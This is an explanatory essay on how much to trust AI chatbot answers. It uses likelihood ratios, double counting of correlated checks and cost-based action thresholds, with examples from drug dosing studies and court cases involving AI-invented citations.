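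The starting odds matter a lot for surprising claims. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 1% chance that a manufacturer withdrew a common drug last month. A report with a likelihood ratio of 9 would raise that to only about 8%. Schum and Martin make the same point about witnesses, who may need to be more credible when the event they report is rarer.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose models give the right birthday about half the time for people as obscure as the researcher. Suppose also that a model gives the same date in three fresh sessions for 80% of the birthdays it gets right and 20% of those it gets wrong. Three matching answers are then four times as likely if the date is right as if it is wrong, so they raise the degree of belief that the researcher was born on April 9, 1961 from 50% to 80%.

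The reader then asks a second model, which gives the same date. This agreement adds less evidence than the first check did, because both checks mainly detect guessing. The wrong dates that pass the first check will often be ones the model learned from a mistaken page, and the second model may have learned from the same page, since models share many of their errors. If the second model agrees with 90% of the right dates that passed the first check and 60% of the wrong ones, its agreement has a ratio of 1.5, which makes the odds 6 to 1 and the credence 86%. Treating it as an independent check with another ratio of 4 would make the odds 16 to 1 and the credence 94%.

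Of 200 such birthdays, 100 are right and 100 are wrong. The first check leaves 80 right and 20 wrong. Checking against the second model leaves 72 right and 12 wrong, so 72 of the remaining 84, or 86%, are right. The reader who arrived at 94% assumed that only four of the 20 wrong dates would survive the second check.

Schum and Martin found that people often make this mistake. Twenty people judged the evidence in a case where, at four points, two witnesses who seemed about equally credible reported the same thing. When they judged each witness's testimony as a whole, they gave the second witness about as much weight as the first. When the researchers had them estimate the separate probabilities behind each judgment and combined these with a formula, the second witness received clearly less weight at all four points.

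*Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, is an extreme example. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* recounts that the lawyers used ChatGPT for research and filed a brief citing at least six court decisions that did not exist. When the other side and the court challenged the citations, the lawyers submitted apparent copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. Such a copy has a ratio of about 1, since ChatGPT could produce one whether or not the case was real.

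### How much confidence an action needs

A credence of 86% may be plenty for one purpose and too little for another. In 1975, Pauker and Kassirer worked out a similar problem for doctors who must decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. As *The threshold model revisited* sets out, their model compares the average value of treating with the average value of not treating:

treating: pU₁ + (1 − p)U₂

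not treating: pU₃ + (1 − p)U₄

Here p is the probability that the patient has the disease. The four values of U measure how good the outcome is for a sick patient who gets the treatment (U₁), a healthy one who gets it (U₂), a sick one who doesn't (U₃) and a healthy one who doesn't (U₄).

The same comparison works for a claim. Let B be what the reader gains by acting on the claim if it is true (U₁ − U₃), and C what the reader loses by acting on it if it is false (U₄ − U₂). Acting is better on average when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which means when

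p > C/(C + B)

If the possible loss and gain are equal, the threshold for acting on a claim is 50%. If the loss is nine times the gain, the threshold is 90%, as on the proposed exams that subtract nine points for a wrong answer and award one for a right answer.

*Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives examples of a low and a high threshold. Doctors may treat a patient for malaria even when they think it is not very likely, because malaria can kill and they need to act quickly. They want to be nearly certain that a suspicious spot on a lung is cancer before starting chemotherapy. The threshold for acting on a claim depends on what the reader intends to do, so a single claim can have several thresholds.

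### Whether to check first

The reader can use the threshold to decide whether to act when no more evidence is available, but usually there is a source to consult. Suppose that checking would settle the matter and that the reader would otherwise act on the claim. The claim is false with probability 1 − p, in which case checking prevents a loss of C. Checking is therefore worthwhile if (1 − p)C outweighs the time, effort and money it takes.

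A reader whose credence is below the threshold would do nothing without a check, so checking gives them the chance to act on a true claim, which is worth pB on average. In either case, the check is worth the smaller of the two amounts. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* adds that a medical test is useful only if its result is likely to influence the patient's care. By the same reasoning, a patient who needs 99.9% certainty about a dose gains nothing from asking a third chatbot if its agreement could not raise their credence that far.

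The table applies both rules to the three claims, with dollar amounts standing for money, embarrassment or injury:

| Claim and use | Credence | Loss if false (C) | Gain if true (B) | Threshold | Value of a check | Cost of a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty date, in a letter | 99.8% | $20 | $5 | 80% | $0.04 | $0.50 |
| Treaty date, in a textbook | 99.8% | $5,000 | $5 | 99.9% | $4.99 | $0.50 |
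| Birthday, for a greeting card | 86% | $5 | $5 | 50% | $0.71 | $2 |
| Birthday, in a published biography | 86% | $90 | $10 | 90% | $8.57 | $2 |
| Dose limit, for taking the drug | 93% | $50,000 | $50 | 99.9% | $46.55 | $1 |

The letter writer can use 1648 without looking it up, but the textbook's publisher should spend a minute checking it. A biographer should ask the researcher before publishing, though someone sending the researcher a card can rely on the model. Double counting would have led the biographer to publish without asking, because 94% is above the threshold for publishing and 86% is below it.

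The 93% for the dose is probably too high. It assumes that the model is right about such limits 90% of the time, and that getting the same answer repeatedly multiplies the odds by only 1.5, because an outdated limit would also come up every time. Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026), in *User Beware*, asked the free versions of six chatbots how much of two antibiotics to give to critically ill patients with kidney injury. The answers scored an average of 63% for agreement with the medical literature, ranging from 28% for Google's Gemini to 94% for OpenEvidence, a product built for clinicians. These questions were much harder than asking for the maximum dose of an ordinary drug, and the researchers asked them in mid-2025.

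In that study, repeating a question often exposed the problem. When the same person asked ChatGPT three times, the highest daily dose was on average more than five times the lowest. But *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function* (Barbonus, Sultzer and Bertsche, 2026) tested four chatbots from 2024 on the records of 100 elderly patients and found that the quality of the answers hardly changed when the researchers asked again eight days later. For three of the four, answers got worse as patients' kidney function declined. A patient with badly damaged kidneys could therefore get similar answers twice from a chatbot that performs worst on cases like theirs.

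Even another piece of evidence with a ratio of 100 would only raise the patient's confidence from 90% to just below the threshold, and reading the drug's label takes only a minute.

### If the inputs are guesses

An obvious objection is that nobody knows these numbers, so the results only look precise. The starting point for the birthday could easily be 10% or 70% instead of 50%, and the combined ratio of 6 for the two checks could be 3 or 12. The way to find out how much this matters is to try them all:

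| Chance of being right before the checks | Combined ratio of 3 | Combined ratio of 6 | Combined ratio of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 40% | 57% |
| 30% | 56% | 72% | 84% |
| 50% | 75% | 86% | 92% |
| 70% | 88% | 93% | 97% |

The credence ranges from 25% to 97%, so the objection is right about the number, but the decisions are more stable. Sending the card makes sense in 10 of the 12 cases, and publishing the date without checking makes sense in three. Asking the researcher before publishing costs $2 and is worth between $2.50 and $8.75 in every case, so the biographer should ask and doesn't need to settle whether the credence is 40% or 92%.

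The decision about the dose is even more stable. Reading the label is worth at least $5 if the credence is anywhere from 50% to 99% and the loss is anywhere from $500 to $50,000. The low end of the loss range allows for the possibility that a wrong dose does much less damage than the table assumes, and Barbonus and colleagues rated the possible harm from the chatbots' answers as mild at most, on average.

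If small changes in the inputs would change the decision, the best response is usually to improve the input that matters most, for example by asking the model for ten similar birthdays that the reader already knows. Some evidence also suggests that breaking a judgment into parts helps even when every part is a guess. The 20 people in Schum and Martin's study agreed with each other most when they estimated the parts separately, though their agreement doesn't show that they were right.

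### Invented cases in court filings

Lawyers face this decision whenever a model suggests a case to cite. Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and data scientist, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone relied on AI-invented content, along with a few in which AI use remained unconfirmed. According to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025), the database grew from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 in mid-December. By May 17, 2026, Charlotin listed 1,455. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, found 2,184 in the October 10 version, including 1,492 from the United States.

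In the US, 885 of the 2,184 entries concern people representing themselves and 587 involve lawyers. Some entries record only a warning, so the total is not a count of punished lawyers. It also doesn't show how often models invent cases, because nobody knows how many filings used AI or how many false citations went unnoticed.

Among the US entries involving lawyers, 158 give a dollar amount, which may include the other side's legal fees. The median is $3,000 and the largest is $110,204.38. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a case near the median, in which a federal magistrate judge in Delaware imposed $3,000 sanctions on two attorneys. A few courts have imposed much harsher penalties. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* (2026) describes *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, in which a lawyer kept submitting false citations after opposing counsel had pointed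 them out, and the judge entered a default judgment against his client.

Suppose a lawyer is 98% confident that a case exists and supports the argument. Citing it gains the lawyer $200 if that is right and loses $3,000 if it is wrong, so citing is worthwhile on average if the lawyer is more than about 94% confident. The lawyer's confidence is above that threshold, but the expected loss from an error is still $60 (0.02 × $3,000). Looking the case up might take five minutes, or $25 of the lawyer's time, so the lawyer should check before citing it.

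The risk also grows with the number of citations. With 20 citations, each with an independent 98% chance of being good, there is a 33% chance that at least one is bad. In a New York appeal, *Deutsche Bank v. LeTennier*, a lawyer whose papers contained 23 fake citations told the court that 90% of the citations were accurate. The court still imposed $7,500 in sanctions on him, including $2,500 for pursuing a frivolous appeal.

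Output from legal research software still needs checking. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% for research systems that use retrieval. These rates are shares of responses, and a response can contain several citations, so they don't translate directly into a credence for one cited case. AI models can also invent facts about a case. According to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*, New Mexico's high court found that ChatGPT had made up police testimony.

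### Rules that skip the calculation

If the lawyer were 99.5% confident, the expected loss would fall to $15, and by this calculation looking the case up would no longer be worth $25. But courts don't let lawyers make that choice. New York's court system rule on AI, Part 161, took effect on June 1, 2026. It permits lawyers to use AI without disclosing it. Its model rule, which individual judges may adopt, requires lawyers to "carefully review" their papers and "independently ensure" that these contain no fabricated material. UNC Law Library mentions another state's new rule, under which filings must include verification that the authorities cited "exist and are accurately cited."

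One reason for such rules is that the lawyer's calculation leaves out other people's losses. Opposing lawyers and judges have to search for cases that don't exist. In a Mississippi case that NYSBA describes, the court complained that the false material took far longer to answer than to create. If nobody notices the error, a client or an opponent could lose because of a made-up precedent.

Wikipedia's verifiability policy is similar. It requires volunteer editors to cite a reliable source for quotations and for anything that someone has challenged or is likely to challenge. Other editors may remove material that needs a source and lacks one, and anyone who wants to restore it must provide the source. An editor's certainty does not count. The treaty date could stay without a footnote unless someone challenged it, but the researcher's birthday would need a source because Wikipedia is stricter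 about living people. It generally wants a full date of birth to have appeared widely in reliable sources, or in a source linked to the person.

This policy suits an encyclopedia that anyone can edit, because readers can't see how carefully an anonymous editor judged a claim, but they can open a citation. However, Wikipedia leaves out some facts that nobody has published. The policy can also let in a false claim that has a respectable source, such as a drug label that the manufacturer has since replaced.

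Whether a flat rule beats individual judgment depends on how good the judgment is and how much errors cost. Suppose an editor has 1,000 claims, of which 20 are false. Each costs $1 to check, and each false one that gets through does $100 of damage. The options compare as follows:

| Policy | Checking | Damage from missed errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check everything | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
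| A good editor checks the 100 most doubtful and finds 15 errors | $100 | $500 | $600 |
| A poor editor checks 100 no better than random ones and finds 2 errors | $100 | $1,800 | $1,900 |

An editor who checks 100 claims has to find at least 12 of the 20 errors to beat the flat rule. If each error did $1,000 of damage, even the good editor's choices would cost $5,100, compared with $1,000 for the flat rule. A flat rule is therefore best when checking costs little compared with an error, when people are poor judges of which claims are doubtful, or when someone else pays for their mistakes. All three apply to case citations, where an invented case can look just like a real one.

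Legal scholars have not settled the same question about evidence, which is whether to have rules at all or to let judges and juries consider everything relevant. *Inefficient Evidence* (Stein, 2013) traces this dispute to Jeremy Bentham in the early nineteenth century. Friedman (2015), in *Jack Weinstein and the Missing Pieces of the Hearsay Puzzle*, argues for replacing the strict definition of hearsay and its long list of exemptions. He thinks the case for this became compelling once *Crawford* separated the protection of defendants' right to confront witnesses from the hearsay rule.

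A ban on unsourced claims works badly when a mistake does little harm and the claim could lead to better evidence. Suppose a genealogist has only the model's date for the researcher's birthday and is deciding whether to spend an hour looking for it in a parish register. If a wasted hour costs $20 and finding the entry is worth $200, the threshold for searching is only 9%. The lowest credence in the earlier table, 25%, therefore justifies the search, although it is far too low to justify publishing the date.
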